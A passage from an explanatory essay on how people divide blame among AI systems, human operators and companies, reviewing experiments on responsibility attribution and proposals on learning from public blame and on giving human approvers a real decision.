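The second study didn't require the answers to add up to 100%. Its 163 participants rated each party separately, and those who read about a more human-like AI blamed it more without blaming anyone else significantly less. The fixed total may therefore explain much of the company's apparent relief, because a larger share for the AI forces a smaller share for someone else. It also builds in the assumption that Bhargava and Velasquez reject. But it can't by itself explain why the company benefited rather than the programmer.

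Some evidence suggests that an AI's involvement dilutes a person's perceived responsibility even when ratings need not add up to a fixed total. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to rate the responsibility of a driver and an AI warning system separately, each on a 200-point scale. After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the system had been active than if it had been switched off, and the system 47 points more responsible, even though they called it a tool. When the researchers removed the AI label and asked 194 other people, the active device drew no extra blame. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points on average, although the main analysis did not find this significant. The AI label clearly increased the blame placed on the device, but how much it reduced the driver's blame is less clear.

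Meier and colleagues ran three studies, with 628 participants in total, of cases where a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whichever one was the machine.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. In four experiments, participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, but weren't told which member was at fault. They set a slider between the two members, where 100 meant that the first member, who was always human, was responsible.

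| Member judged | Mistake | Participants in the experiment | Score with a human teammate | Score with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Discrimination | 302 | 41 | 48 |
| Another employee | Falsified records | 602 | 51 | About 65 |
| Another employee | Filing error | The same 602 | 54 | 65 |
| Oneself | Unaffordable loans | 296 | 48 | 59 |
| Another employee | Discrimination | 601 | 55 | 64 |
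| Oneself | Discrimination | The same 601 | 45 | 56 |

People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when they themselves were the human. They also thought the human had more freedom to decide than the AI did, and in the second experiment this belief explained a little under half of the effect.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Joo compared a more human-like AI with a less human-like one, and Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. People can blame an AI named Tony more than a nameless program but less than a person. Joo's participants also blamed the AI less than they blamed the company throughout.

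The stories also gave people different information. Meier and colleagues' participants could see who had broken a norm, and they assigned blame accordingly. In the bank story, customers and auditors knew only that the team had erred, so participants had to guess who was at fault, and they seem to have guessed it was the member with more freedom.

The slider in the bank experiments had only two ends, so participants could not blame the bank, which seriously limits what the experiments can show about whether companies escape blame. The retailer's directors might benefit from both patterns. If they gave the ordering agent a name and a personality, some of the public's blame might move from the company to the agent. If they had a junior manager work beside it, she might be blamed instead. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilot and cruise control, describes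 a similar case, in which the focus stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of what humans did.

### Learning from misplaced blame

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that institutions should not dismiss blame of AI as scapegoating. In their view, AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because they lack intention, moral understanding and the capacity to repair a wrong, but the public's blame can still help investigators find out what went wrong.

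They distinguish three kinds of complaint, each of which suggests different people to question. Someone who says "I don't know how it works" reveals a lack of transparency. Someone who says "I couldn't change what it decided" reveals that the system has taken too much authority from people. Someone who says that it should never have been allowed to happen points to a broken moral or safety standard.

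The main example is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American insurer. In 2023, families of deceased patients alleged that a program called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. They also alleged that the company knew the program was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the program only guided human reviewers, who made every decision. There are people to question on either account, because the reviewers had an enacting role if the company is right, and whoever kept the program in use had an authorizing role if the families are right.

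Killoran and Park do not test whether sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right failure. A patient who says she couldn't change the decision may not know that a reviewer could have changed it but had orders not to. Her complaint is a good reason to interview the reviewer but weak evidence about what he was free to do. Still, the proposal has an advantage they don't mention. It would work even if they were wrong about AI, because the retailer should trace who wrote the agent's instructions whether or not the agent shares the blame.

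### Giving an approver a real decision

Companies often try to keep people answerable by having a human approve what an AI system proposes. According to Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, this person must understand the proposed decision and know enough about how the system works. She must also know the relevant moral and legal considerations, be able to give them due weight, and have enough time for a proper review.

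These requirements help explain List's condition that a person in an enacting role must act knowingly. The retailer's manager, who handles 400 approvals a day, doesn't meet this condition, so her signature only makes her easy to blame. Whoever set her workload had a designing role.

Buddeberg adds that when nobody can understand how a system reached its conclusion, even a well-qualified approver can't justify the conclusion and can at most explain why people used the system. The girl's father could then reasonably ask why the retailer let a system that nobody understood decide whether to sell baby formula, and the people who authorized it should be able to answer him.
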